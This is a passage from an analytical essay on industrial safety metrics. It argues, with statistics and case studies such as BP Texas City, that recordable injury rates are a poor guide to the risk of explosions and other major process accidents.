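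These calculations assume that injuries are independent and that risk is constant, which Hallowell and colleagues accept as reasonable over long periods. But one fire can hurt a dozen people, and a site is more dangerous during a maintenance shutdown than in a quiet month. When the assumptions fail in these ways, injury counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, so a real change is even harder to detect than calculated.

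### What years without a disaster can tell

A plant's record of no major accidents is more direct evidence about the risk of one than its injury rate is, but it still provides very little information.

If major accidents happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of having none in n years is e^(−rn). The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. This happens when rn is about 3, so the upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

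r = 3 ÷ n

Twenty years without a major accident are therefore compatible with a true rate of 0.15 a year, or one every six or seven years. A plant would need 300 such years to rule out a rate of one a century. Havtil, the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator, recorded no fatal accidents on the country's continental shelf in 2025. Taken alone, that result is compatible with an average of up to three fatal accidents a year.

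Most plants that have gone 20 years without a major accident are much safer than the upper bound suggests, but that record is weak evidence of which ones are. In the invented example of the overfilled column, a failed trip raised the frequency of major accidents from once in 10,000 years to once in 100. The chance of 20 years without a major accident is 99.8 per cent with a working trip and 82 per cent with a failed one. After 20 such years, a board that had initially thought the two equally likely should be about 55 per cent confident that the trip works, whereas a technician could find out by testing it.

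Pooling data from several sites helps somewhat. A company with five refineries and 20 clean years at each has 100 refinery-years, which lowers the upper bound to 0.03 a year for each refinery. But this assumes that the refineries are alike and have stayed the same for 20 years. The Baker Panel found large differences among BP's five refineries. And if someone bypassed a trip last month, the earlier clean years are not evidence of how safe the plant is without it.

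### A study of construction companies

The calculations so far rest on a model of how injuries happen. Hallowell and colleagues also tested the injury rate on real records. Their study came out of the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a group of companies and researchers. Ten of its member construction companies supplied monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked. The companies' work ranged from commercial buildings to power lines and oil and gas projects.

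The researchers in effect tested how well a company's past injury rate predicted its later one. They fitted several statistical models to each company's record and kept the one that described it best without needless complication. They then tested that model on repeated samples of the data and used simulations to estimate how much of the variation was due to chance.

The injury rate predicted very little. The researchers report that it was 96 to 98 per cent random, and that past rates had reasonable predictive power only with at least 100 months of data, more than eight years. They found no association between the injury rate and deaths. They conclude that companies should not use the rate to judge the risk of fatal accidents, choose contractors, reward managers or evaluate safety programmes. They consider it useful, at best, for comparing industries over long periods.

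The study's total of 3.26 trillion hours worked over 15 years (17 in the list of findings at the front) is almost certainly wrong. At 2,000 hours a year, that would take about 109 million full-time workers for all 15 years, or nearly 11 million at each company. No construction company is close to that size.

The figure of 3.26 trillion hours also contradicts the main finding of heavy randomness in the injury rate. Spread over ten companies and 180 months, it comes to 1.8 billion hours per company per month. At a rate of 1.0, that is about 9,000 injuries a month, and chance would move such a count by only about 1 per cent. If "trillion" should have been "billion", the numbers fit the finding much better. Each company would have about 11,000 workers and nine injuries a month, and chance would typically move the monthly count by a third. This correction is a guess, but a plausible one. It would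 leave the finding intact and make the data set a thousand times smaller than stated.

The paper explains the "96 to 98 per cent" in two different ways. In one place it is the share of trials in which the best model failed to predict the observed rate, and in another it is the share of changes in the rate that are due to chance. On either reading, the percentage depends on the size of the companies and the length of the periods, so it is not a fixed property of injury rates. Some differences between rates are still meaningful. Airlines have a higher injury rate than banks, and chance explains almost none of that difference because the comparison covers millions of workers.

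The result on deaths is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper gives neither the number of deaths nor a confidence interval for the association, although it urges others to report intervals. It leaves the details to a doctoral thesis by one of its authors. If the data cover 3.26 billion hours and the companies had the same death rate as the European oil companies in 2024 (1.37 per 100 million hours), there would have been about 45 deaths in 1,800 company-months. Construction may well have a higher death rate, but with so few deaths, the analysis could easily miss a moderate link between injuries and deaths.

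The lack of association isn't enough to establish the study's conclusion that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, because an injury rate that is nearly all noise should show hardly any association with anything. Even if the underlying risks of injury and death were perfectly correlated, and chance accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the injury rate, the rate's correlation with deaths could be no higher than about 0.17 (the square root of 0.03). The randomness of deaths would reduce that further. The study still gives good grounds for not using a company's injury rate as a guide to its risk of fatal accidents.

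Finally, the study covered construction companies, where a fatal fall from a scaffold, for example, results from a personal safety hazard. The results about noise also apply to refineries, because noise depends on the number of injuries and not on their causes. The results about deaths don't apply in the same way, because even a strong link between injuries and deaths on building sites would not show whether injuries go together with releases and explosions. Researchers can only find that out from plants that record both.

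## Do minor injuries and major accidents go together?

Many safety managers have believed that a company that prevents small accidents will also prevent large ones. If they are right, injuries and explosions depend on the same underlying conditions, so an injury rate gives some information about the risk of an explosion even though process events cause few injuries. Chance variation makes such a link almost impossible to see in one company's rate, but researchers who pool data from many plants or many years might still find it.

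### The accident triangle

The belief owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he claimed that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since, with the major injury at the top. Heinrich's "minor" injuries were scratches and bruises that needed first aid. His "major" injuries were any that led to an insurance claim or a report to the state compensation authorities, so a broken finger could qualify. He warned managers that if they waited for the major injury, they would miss 329 chances to correct the fault behind it.

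Frank Bird of the Insurance Company of North America repeated the exercise in 1969 with far more data. He analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies, whose employees had worked more than 3 billion hours. For each serious injury he found about 10 minor injuries and 30 accidents that damaged property. He also put 600 near misses at the base of his triangle, but that number came from interviews with workers and is much less certain than the others.

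People use the triangle to support two separate claims. One is that the ratios are stable, so anyone who counts accidents will find roughly 29 minor injuries for each major one. The other is that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so removing the causes of minor accidents also removes the causes of major ones.

Minor and major accidents can occur in a steady ratio without sharing a cause. A city might have about the same number of bee stings per fatal car crash every year, but preventing stings would not make the roads safer. Accidents can also share a cause without occurring in a steady ratio. Broken ladders can cause both bruises and deaths, and the ratio depends on how high people climb.

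Fred Manuele, an American safety consultant, tried to check Heinrich's evidence but could not find the original records. He also doubted that anyone in the 1920s could have counted accidents that hurt nobody. Later editions of Heinrich's book describe the 330 accidents as being of the same kind and happening to the same person. That claim is much narrower than one about all the accidents at a plant, and it makes no sense for some kinds of accident, such as falls from a tall chimney, where the first fall is likely to cause serious injury.

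The ratios are not stable over time either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the recordable injury rate in private industry fell by more than a fifth between 2009 and 2019, from 3.6 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers in both years.

In 2002 Andrew Hale, a safety scientist at Delft, called the claim that minor and major accidents have the same causes an urban myth, which people had repeated without comparing how the two actually happen. He argued that a company can learn about major accidents from a minor one only if the same sequence of events could have ended much worse. A small leak from a pipe joint qualifies because it could have been a large leak, but a cut finger in the canteen doesn't, since it could not have become an explosion.

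### Triangles within one type of accident

Hale's argument still allows for a triangle limited to a single type of hazard. Linda Bellamy and colleagues sorted more than 20,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands by hazard, such as falls from ladders, contact with moving machine parts and releases from closed vessels. The proportion of victims who died differed greatly between hazards. But Bellamy found that, within a single hazard, people could learn something about the causes of the more severe accidents from the less severe ones.

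The European refining figures also show large differences between hazards. The table combines two of Banner and Davidson's annual editions and covers fuel distribution and petrol stations as well as refineries.

| Type of accident | Lost-workday injuries, 2023–2024 | Deaths, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and trips | 387 | 0 |
| Falls from height | 107 | 0 |
| Explosion or burns | 83 | 6 |
| Confined space | 1 | 4 |
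| All types | 1,227 | 15 |

Overall there were about 82 injuries for each death. For explosions and burns there were about 14, and confined spaces caused more deaths than injuries. Two years is a short period, and one explosion caused five of the deaths, but the longer record shows a similar pattern. Explosions and burns accounted for 27 of the 58 deaths between 2015 and 2024, but less than 7 per cent of lost-workday injuries in 2024.

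A triangle that mixes hazards can mislead even if the ratio for each hazard never changes. Suppose a site has 100 ordinary injuries a year, of which one in 1,000 is fatal on average, and two injuries from fires, of which one in ten is fatal. It can expect 0.3 deaths a year, or one for every 340 injuries. If a campaign against slips halves the ordinary injuries, total injuries fall from 102 to 52, but expected deaths fall only from 0.3 to 0.25, because most of the risk of death came from the fires. A manager who relied on the overall ratio would have expected deaths to fall by about half too.

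For a process plant, a useful accident triangle would therefore have explosions at the top and leaks, failed automatic shutdowns and overfilled vessels below. Minor injuries such as sprained wrists belong in a separate triangle.

### Counting only the injuries that could have killed

Some companies have responded to the criticism by sorting injuries and near misses by how bad the outcome could have been, and giving most of their attention to those that could have killed or permanently disabled someone. Safety specialists call these SIF programmes, for "serious injuries and fatalities". Around 2011, the consultancy BST studied seven large companies and found that about a fifth of recordable injuries had the potential to be that serious.

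Sorting events by potential severity requires a rule, because people tend to underrate the danger when they already know that nobody was badly hurt. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of American electricity companies, sorts events by whether they released more than about 500 foot-pounds of energy and whether a control aimed at that energy was in place and working. A person of average weight who falls one metre passes the threshold, and so does a 2-kilogram spanner dropped from about 35 metres. Under this method, such a spanner landing beside someone counts as more serious than a cut that needs stitches.

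Unlike the recordable rate, this method accounts for how bad an event could have been. But if a company counts only a fifth of its injuries, random variation in its rate is more than twice as large in percentage terms. These programmes also still focus on harm to individuals, so a fall from a scaffold ranks high. Including releases brings a programme closer to process safety, but only if staff recognise that a gas cloud that drifted away from an empty yard could have killed people.

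Safety measures can move in opposite directions even within one company and one quarter. *Second quarter 2026 safety results* (2026), from the Norwegian oil company Equinor, gives a recordable injury rate of 2.8 per million hours over the previous 12 months, up from 2.7 a quarter earlier. The rate of serious incidents, which includes serious injuries, fell from 0.26 to 0.25. Oil and gas leaks over 12 months fell from nine to five. The two 12-month periods share nine months, so the whole drop comes from there being four fewer leaks in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. None of these changes is large enough to mean much, but a reader who saw only the injury rate would have thought that Equinor's safety had got slightly worse.

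### The case for a common culture

People who believe that the two kinds of safety go together can argue that both depend on how well a company is run, without relying on Heinrich's ratios. The same refinery managers oversee both ladders and process columns. The supervisor at Texas City who initialled alarm checks that nobody had finished might just as easily have initialled an unfinished scaffold inspection.

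Some procedures serve both personal and process safety. Before a welder starts work on a pipe, someone has to isolate it, test the air for gas and sign a permit. Those steps protect the welder from burns and keep a flame away from flammable vapour. Reporting habits may also carry over from minor hazards to major ones. A worker who reported a loose handrail and saw it fixed has a reason to report a leaking seal, while one who was blamed for a sprained ankle will probably not report either problem.

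Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data*, call this idea "synergies of excellence" and note that companies also apply it to quality and maintenance. They cite a survey that asked about management commitment, workers' knowledge, supervision and employee involvement. Scores at 12 plants correlated closely with the plants' average injury rates over three years. This is decent evidence that management affects injuries, but it doesn't show whether the same qualities prevent releases.

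Industry figures offer some support for a link between the two. AFPM, the trade association of American refiners and petrochemical makers, ranks petrochemical manufacturing first and refining joint second for low injury rates among nearly 500 manufacturing industries. It also reports that the rate of Tier 1 events has fallen by 55 per cent in refining and 42 per cent in petrochemicals since 2011. It credits its members' safety culture for both results. However, the injury rankings do not show whether injuries fell over the same years.

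Even if injuries also fell, two numbers that improve over the same decade may be otherwise unrelated. Better equipment, newer plants and more automation could reduce each for separate reasons.

Year-to-year changes avoid some of that problem, because long trends matter less over a single year. In Banner and Davidson's European data, the lost-workday injury rate rose in 2023 and fell in 2024. Tier 1 events at refineries did the same, going from 61 to 74 and then to 56. But the combined count of Tier 1 and the less serious Tier 2 events fell in both years, from 208 to 200 and then to 184. With only two changes to compare, the data could be used to support or dispute a link, depending on which count is chosen.

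One further difficulty for the common-culture view is that many injuries happen outside the systems that protect the process. A trip on a kerb, for example, does not test the permit system. Banner and Davidson report that in 2024, 88 per cent of lost-workday injuries to the refineries' own staff happened during work that needed neither a permit nor a set procedure. The exact figure is doubtful, because the definitions changed that year and companies may apply them differently.

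The other difficulty, Elliott and colleagues point out, is that fewer injuries soon reduce a company's workers' compensation costs, while the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and far off. A well-run company that responds to costs could therefore become very good at preventing injuries but remain mediocre at preventing releases.

So culture may well affect both kinds of safety without making one a good guide to the other. Suppose that differences in culture explain a share *a* of the variation in plants' underlying injury rates and a share *b* of the variation in their underlying risk of a major accident. If everything else that affects each is independent, and culture pushes both in the same direction, the correlation between the two is

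r = √(a × b)

If a common culture accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in both injury rates and major accident risk, the correlation between the two is 0.3. A plant's true injury rate would then account for 9 per cent of the variation in major accident risk (the square of 0.3), leaving 91 per cent to instruments, design, inspection and so on. Chance variation in the recorded rate would reduce the 9 per cent further. People who disagree about the common culture may therefore be disagreeing about how large these shares are, which only data on both kinds of accident can settle.

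### A comparison of 1,086 American plants

Elliott and colleagues combined accident reports and worker injury figures from two US government databases. Since the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency has required plants that store more than set amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances to file a risk management plan, which includes their accidents over the previous five years. By December 2000, 15,219 facilities had filed one. OSHA separately collected injury figures from many of the larger employers. The databases had no common identifier, so the researchers matched facilities by name and street address. The matched data covered 1,086 facilities, with an average of 404 workers each, from 1996 to 2000.

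The study covered two kinds of outcome. The first was any reported chemical accident that injured someone, on or off the site. The second was any accident that killed someone, caused at least $100,000 of property damage, harmed the environment, or led people to evacuate or shelter indoors. A facility could fall into both groups.

| Type of chemical accident | Facilities with one | Their average injury rate | Facilities without one | Their average injury rate |
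|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused an injury | 95 | 3.36 | 985 | 3.42 |
| Caused death, major damage, evacuation, sheltering or environmental harm | 53 | 2.62 | 1,027 | 3.46 |

The rates are recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. The 53 facilities with the more serious consequences had an average rate 24 per cent lower than the rest (p = .039, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time). Taken at face value, facilities with lower rates were more likely to have had a serious accident.

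Differences between the plants could also explain this result. Poultry processors have high injury rates because workers use knives and walk on wet floors all day, but most hold only modest amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as the ammonia in their refrigeration systems. Petrochemical plants have few injuries but hold much more explosive material. A comparison that ignores this partly measures the difference between the two industries.

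To correct for it, the researchers gave each facility a "total hazard" score. For each regulated chemical they divided the largest amount on site by the amount at which reporting becomes compulsory, took the logarithm to base 2, and added up the results:

total hazard = Σ log₂(maximum quantity ÷ threshold quantity)

A plant with one chemical at four times its threshold scores 2, and each further doubling of the quantity adds 1. More dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds, so a ton of a very toxic chemical adds more to the score than a ton of a milder one. The correlation between the score and the injury rate was −0.44, which confirmed that the more hazardous plants tended to have lower injury rates.

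The researchers then fitted a model that estimated the odds of an accident at each injury rate for plants with the same hazard score. They allowed the relationship to be curved, because the risk might rise only at one end of the range of injury rates. After they adjusted for hazard, the apparent benefit of having more injuries disappeared, and there was no statistically significant link in either direction. The p-values were .14 for accidents with injuries and .091 for accidents without, both above the usual cut-off of .05.

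The curve for accidents with injuries rose at the high end, among facilities with more than 10 recordable cases per 100 workers, which is about three times the average. The other curve had no consistent trend. When the researchers looked separately at 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers, the plants with the highest injury rates again seemed to have more accidents that hurt people, but these results could also easily be due to chance (p = .13 and .46, respectively).

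Elliott and colleagues found no support for the hypothesis that a low injury rate is sufficient for a low risk of chemical accidents, which would mean that a plant with few injuries can expect few releases. They found limited support for a second hypothesis, that a low injury rate is necessary but not sufficient. This would mean that a plant with many injuries does not have a low risk of chemical accidents, while a plant with few injuries may or may not have a low risk.

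The study is the closest thing to a direct test at process plants, but its failure to find a link is weak evidence that none exists. A simpler analysis would split the facilities into two halves, one with low injury rates and one with high rates, and compare their accidents. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in the more serious accidents, it would need about 17 in one half and 36 in the other, more than twice as many. For accidents with injuries, it would need a split of about 35 to 60. The study could therefore have missed a moderate link, of the sort that a common culture might produce.

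Other features of the data could also hide a link. A facility with 404 workers and the average injury rate has about 14 cases a year, and chance alone typically shifts that number by about a quarter. Some facilities may have supplied only one year of injury figures. Plants reported their own accidents to one agency and injuries to another, so a careless plant could appear to have few of either. The hazard score is crude because it reflects how much hazardous material a plant stores, but not whether the plant heats, compresses or mixes it.

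One bias works in the opposite direction, because a chemical release that injures ten employees also adds ten cases to the plant's injury count. This would create some correlation between injury rates and accidents with injuries even if ladder injuries and chemical releases had no cause in common. It is therefore a reason for caution about the rise above 10 cases per 100 workers, which appeared only for accidents with injuries.

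### One company over twelve years

Elliott and colleagues compared different plants over the same years. A board usually wants to know whether its own plants have become safer since last year, which requires records from one organisation over time.

In *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) used 12 years of incident records from an oil and gas company in the Middle East. The company's database did not distinguish process events from personal ones, so two of the researchers independently classified each event from its description and settled disagreements with the third researcher's help. Process events included leaks, spills, fires, equipment failures and shutdowns (trips). Personal events included injuries, illnesses, road accidents and near misses such as a heavy tool falling from a height.

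| Year | Process events | Personal events |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 64 | 45 |
| 2010 | 63 | 37 |
| 2011 | 90 | 49 |
| 2012 | 83 | 33 |
| 2013 | 64 | 16 |
| 2014 | 78 | 7 |
| 2015 | 48 | 18 |
| 2016 | 76 | 26 |
| 2017 | 80 | 12 |
| 2018 | 129 | 13 |
| 2019 | 96 | 12 |
| 2020 | 69 | 7 |
| Total | 940 | 275 |

Personal events fell while process events rose, but the size of the rise depends on the years compared. From 2011 to 2018, personal events fell from 49 to 13 and process events rose from 90 to 129. From 2009 to 2020, personal events fell from 45 to 7 and process events rose only from 64 to 69.

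Comparing the two halves of the period is fairer. The company's personal events more than halved, from 187 in the first six years to 88 in the last six, but process events showed no visible improvement. They rose from 442 to 498, an increase too small to distinguish from the usual variation between years. Across all 12 years, the correlation between the two counts is about −0.15. With so few years, it would have to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant.

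The paper gives counts rather than rates and doesn't report working hours, so the changes could partly reflect the company growing or shrinking. The researchers also had to leave out about a third of the 1,834 recorded events, mostly because the record named no department or the description was too vague. Better reporting could have increased the number of recorded process events even as the plants improved. Changes in reporting could also explain the fall in personal events, but only if staff had become more willing to report leaks and less willing to report injuries.

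Payne and colleagues were mainly interested in "safety climate", employees' shared view of how seriously their organisation takes safety in practice. Between October 2018 and January 2019, 748 employees and contractors in 36 departments answered a questionnaire, a response rate of about three-quarters. Thirty-one questions covered safety in general, such as whether supervisors enforce safe procedures. Another 14 covered process safety, including whether the site tolerates improper bypassing and out-of-date drawings. Nine of those 14 were based on the Baker Panel's survey at BP.

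People who rated their workplace highly for general safety usually rated it highly for process safety as well. The correlation was 0.77 across individuals and 0.73 across departments. This may not confirm the common-culture view because, as Payne and colleagues point out, employees may not have distinguished between the two kinds of safety when they answered. Each person answered both sets of questions in one sitting, which tends to make the answers agree.

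General safety climate scores had no significant correlation with either kind of event in any year. Process safety climate scores had a significant correlation with process events in three of the 12 years (2010, 2011 and 2013), but departments with more events in those years unexpectedly had better scores in 2018. The researchers suggest that managers made improvements in response to the events and that employees noticed them.

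That could be right, but the correlations were positive in every year, including 2019 and 2020, after most people had answered the survey. A simpler explanation is that departments that run dangerous equipment have more process events every year and also get more safety meetings and training. The analysis did not adjust for a department's size or hazards, and with only 36 departments it could have missed quite large effects. Staff also often assigned an event to the department that had to fix the problem instead of the one where it happened.

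In an earlier study, Payne and other colleagues surveyed 7,700 employees at 62 sites of a chemical company and found that process safety culture was related to process events both before and after the survey. So the later result is not a reason to give up on such surveys, but it offers little support for using general attitudes to safety as a measure of process risk.

### Airlines

Aviation offers a test of the triangle that does not involve injured workers. If minor and major accidents of the same general kind go together, airlines that have more minor incidents with their aircraft should also have more fatal crashes. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang examined whether they do in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000).

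They measured risk as the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random dies on it. For each flight they took the fraction of passengers killed, which is 0 if no one dies, 1 if everyone does and 0.2 if a fifth do. They added up these fractions and divided by the number of flights. This avoids treating a crash as worse just because the aircraft was full.

For the largest US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996, they compared this risk with several rates of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures.

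| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so the airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death. The trend over time did not fit the triangle either. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Barnett and Wang concluded that non-fatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety, although safety specialists should still learn from each one.

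Careful airlines might report more, which could account for the doubling of reports but does not fit the table well. Airlines have more freedom to leave out a small incident than a serious accident, so differences in reporting should have made the correlation most negative for incidents, but it was most negative for serious accidents.

The more likely explanation is that there were too few fatal accidents to measure each airline's risk reliably. The seven surviving national airlines and their defunct competitors had 15 accidents with passenger deaths in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996. USAir had more than half of the total risk, but Barnett and Wang calculated that chance would give one airline a share that large about one time in nine, even if all of them were equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'. Like the construction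 companies' injury rates, figures this noisy can hardly correlate with anything. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant.

Minor events may therefore still be useful as warnings, but the airline figures show that even events in the right category, such as damage to an aircraft, need supporting evidence before anyone uses them to rank companies. The same applies to leaks and failed trips at a refinery.

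Norway's offshore industry should be a good place to look for evidence on whether minor injuries and major accidents go together, because the regulator, Havtil, tracks both injuries and precursors of major accidents. Havtil's *Annual Report 2025* describes the overall level of safety as stable and high, but this overall rating cannot show whether injuries and precursors rose and fell together. That would require separate figures for each over many years.

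### What a high or a low rate is worth

A very high injury rate is a stronger reason to worry about a major accident than a very low rate is to feel reassured. A company can reach a low rate without changing the process, for example by installing better handrails, employing older and more careful workers, or pressing people not to report injuries. It is harder for a plant to injure more than 10 in every 100 workers a year without being generally disorganized, unless the work is unusually rough. A rate of 10 might be unremarkable for a slaughterhouse but would be extraordinary for a refinery, so a plant's rate has to be compared with those of plants of the same type.

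Underreporting also makes a low injury rate weaker evidence of good safety. In the survey by Payne and colleagues, people who rated their workplace's safety climate higher said that slightly fewer injuries had gone unreported (the correlations were about −0.1). The effect is tiny, but it implies that a better culture can raise the recorded injury rate. A low recorded rate could therefore result from good management or from workers having learned not to report injuries.

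Suppose the rise found by Elliott and colleagues is real, and plants with more than 10 cases per 100 workers have twice the usual odds of a chemical accident that injures someone. About 9 per cent of all the matched plants had such an accident in five years, and doubling the odds would raise that to about 16 per cent. This would give a director good reason to send an inspector, although about five out of six such plants would still go five years without an accident of this kind. The evidence for even this increase is a trend that was not statistically significant, plus the reasonable argument that disorder spreads.

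At the other end of the range, none of these studies found that plants or airlines with fewer minor accidents had a lower risk of major ones, although none was large enough to rule out a moderate link. The only study that followed a company's injuries and releases over time found that personal events more than halved while process events did not fall. A board whose injury rate has halved therefore cannot assume that the same good management has also made an explosion less likely. It would need to know what brought the injuries down, and whether that change also affected the valves, alarms and start-up procedures.

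## How organisations drift towards disaster while injuries fall

A company can reduce injuries while its risk of an explosion rises. Preventing falls and maintaining pipes are largely separate jobs, and managers have limited money and attention to divide between them. BP's own documents, many of them included in the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), show how this happened at its Texas City refinery.

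### What a company counts and pays for

Workers at Texas City could earn a bonus under BP's Variable Pay Plan. Half of the bonus depended on "cost leadership" and a tenth on safety, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the formula was the recordable injury rate. Managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and the environment usually made up less than 20 per cent. The safety part covered deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents.

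A small group at the refinery measured process safety by tracking unfinished safety actions, equipment inspections and relief valve tests, but by 2004 none of these numbers affected anyone's pay.

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins argues that the bonus at Texas City mattered even though only one-tenth of it depended on safety. Recorded injuries there fell so far that BP paid the whole workforce extra for 2004, a year in which three workers died at the site. He thinks bonuses work partly as praise. For the most senior executives, who may earn far more from shares, a safety bonus can affect only pride and reputation.

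The low rate can't be attributed to the bonus alone, because the refinery also ran a large programme to change workers' behaviour. Observers watched people at work, commented on the spot, and filed 48,000 observations in 2004. They did not usually look at the process or at managers' decisions.

A change to the bonus formula in 2003 gives a better idea of how pay can affect safety work. Until then the formula had included the share of process safety actions that staff had closed. That share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, against a target of 90 per cent, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the new formula. Money was also tight in those years, so the formula may not be the only reason. The 2002 figure may also overstate how much was properly done, since people who are paid to close actions can close them badly.

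Trade associations reward low injury rates too. Johnson, in *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, reports that the refiners' association gave Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, its Gold Award for safety in 2006 and 2007. In April 2010 a fire there killed seven workers. A month later Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, told the association at its safety conference that it was giving awards "based solely on a lack of slips, trips and falls".

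### Under-reporting, contractors and zero-injury campaigns

Paying people for a low injury rate also gives them a reason not to record injuries. Under OSHA's rules, whether an injury is recordable can depend on how it is treated. A cut closed with stitches is recordable, while the same cut closed with adhesive strips counts as first aid. In a 2009 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said that company officials or workers had pressured them to undertreat an injury so that it would not be recorded.

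Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same site. Contractors with a good safety climate had left out 47 per cent of the injuries they should have recorded, and those with a poor climate had left out 81 per cent. If two such contractors each had ten injuries per 100 workers, the one with the good climate would report a rate of 5.3 and the other 1.9, so a client comparing the rates would choose the one with the poor climate.

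Contractors have a particular reason to under-report injuries, because clients often screen bidders by their injury rates. A contractor with 50 full-time workers has a rate of 2.0 after one recordable injury, so a cut finger that needs stitches can decide whether it gets the next job. Some contracts also pay bonuses for low injury rates. The Shaw Group, a construction company, collected more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses for work at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants. Its safety manager there, Walter Cardin, had kept more than 80 injuries out of the figures, including broken bones and torn ligaments. A court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2013.

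"Zero injury" campaigns can add to the pressure not to report injuries. If everyone at a site gets a prize for 365 days without an injury, a worker who reports a sprained ankle on day 301 loses the prize for all her colleagues. The pressure grows as the run gets longer. Supporters answer that any target above zero implies that some injuries are acceptable.

In *UK construction safety*, Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty (2017) compared large British contractors with and without zero-accident policies. Deaths and serious injuries were, if anything, slightly more likely on the "zero" sites. This gives some reason to doubt that the policies prevent the worst injuries. It does not show that they cause harm, because the numbers were small and companies with more dangerous projects may be keener to adopt them.

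Fear of reporting an injury can also stop people from reporting process problems. After the furnace fire at Texas City in March 2004, BP's investigators wrote that "bad news is not encouraged" and that the site's incentives might lead people to hide mistakes. A process problem that hurts nobody is easier to hide than an injury, because there is no patient or medical claim to check the records against.

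### Paying for process safety instead

One remedy is to tie pay to process safety. The Baker Panel recommended doing this for a significant part of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay and of other workers' bonuses. Hopkins agrees but warns that once a measure affects pay, people start trying to improve the measure instead of reducing the danger.

Hopkins worries most about measures of activity. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people complete a course can shorten the course. That makes the training worse, but the manager hasn't lied and may sincerely think the shorter version is good enough. Hopkins considers failure rates, particularly rates of equipment failure, safer measures because understating them takes some dishonesty.

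An injury rate is also a count of failures, and companies routinely understate it, which weakens his argument. Who or what records the failures probably matters more. A computer can log every automatic trip that shuts down a unit, but a person has to decide to report a small leak. Companies also have to define failures carefully. The Baker Panel's definition of a fire included soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, but not a burning rubbish bin in an office.

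Hopkins recommends giving senior managers personal goals that fit their jobs. A personnel manager, for example, can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical posts have enough staff. The goals need not be numerical. At one company he studied, the chief executive rated each manager as having met most of their objectives, met all, exceeded most or exceeded all, and the rating determined pay. This approach makes it harder to cheat with figures, but it depends on the chief executive understanding process safety.

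### Savings whose cost comes later

In 2002 a new director of BP's businesses in the Houston area thought the equipment at the Texas City refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 and raised serious concerns about a major incident, but it rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent. BP's vice president for refining asked how the site had got into such a poor state, and a second team blamed a decade of falling maintenance spending.

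| Spending at Texas City | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Capital spending on safe operation, health and the environment | 1992–2002 | 78% |
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| Maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41% |

Many of these cuts came before BP took over the refinery in its merger with Amoco, around the end of 1998. BP then asked its businesses to cut costs by another 25 per cent, and Texas City's fixed cash costs, adjusted for inflation, fell by 23 per cent in a year. The refinery cut inspectors, engineers, training and fire drills, and spent less on turnarounds, the planned shutdowns in which crews inspect and repair a unit. The head of another BP refinery thought a 25 per cent cut would be unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make it in full.

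Cuts like these save money immediately, but the damage can take years to appear. Suppose a pipe has walls 10 mm thick, needs 4 mm to hold the pressure and loses half a millimetre a year to corrosion. If the plant stops inspecting it, the pipe will burst after 12 years. Until then, the plant saves the cost of inspections, and its output and injury rate look the same as those of a plant that inspects.

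The manager who made the saving has usually left by then. Texas City had nine plant managers after 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Telos, the consultancy that surveyed the workforce, found that managers paid close attention to injuries because injuries counted for or against them while they were in the job. The consequences of neglected equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch".

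A neglected plant can even appear to spend too much on maintenance. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33 per cent in 2003–2004, largely because equipment broke. Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries, found that the site was spending more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity, and in 2004 managers set a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 per cent to close the gap. But a run-down refinery costs more to maintain than a sound one, so the comparison did not show that the money was wasted.

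The money BP did spend also did not go to the area where the explosion later happened. The 2002 study recommended another $235 million for maintenance, mostly for shared infrastructure such as docks and storage tanks. It also proposed a further study of what the process units needed, but nobody carried it out. The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. Late that year, BP ordered another 25 per cent cut in the refinery's capital budget, and the head of the refinery won back less than half of it.

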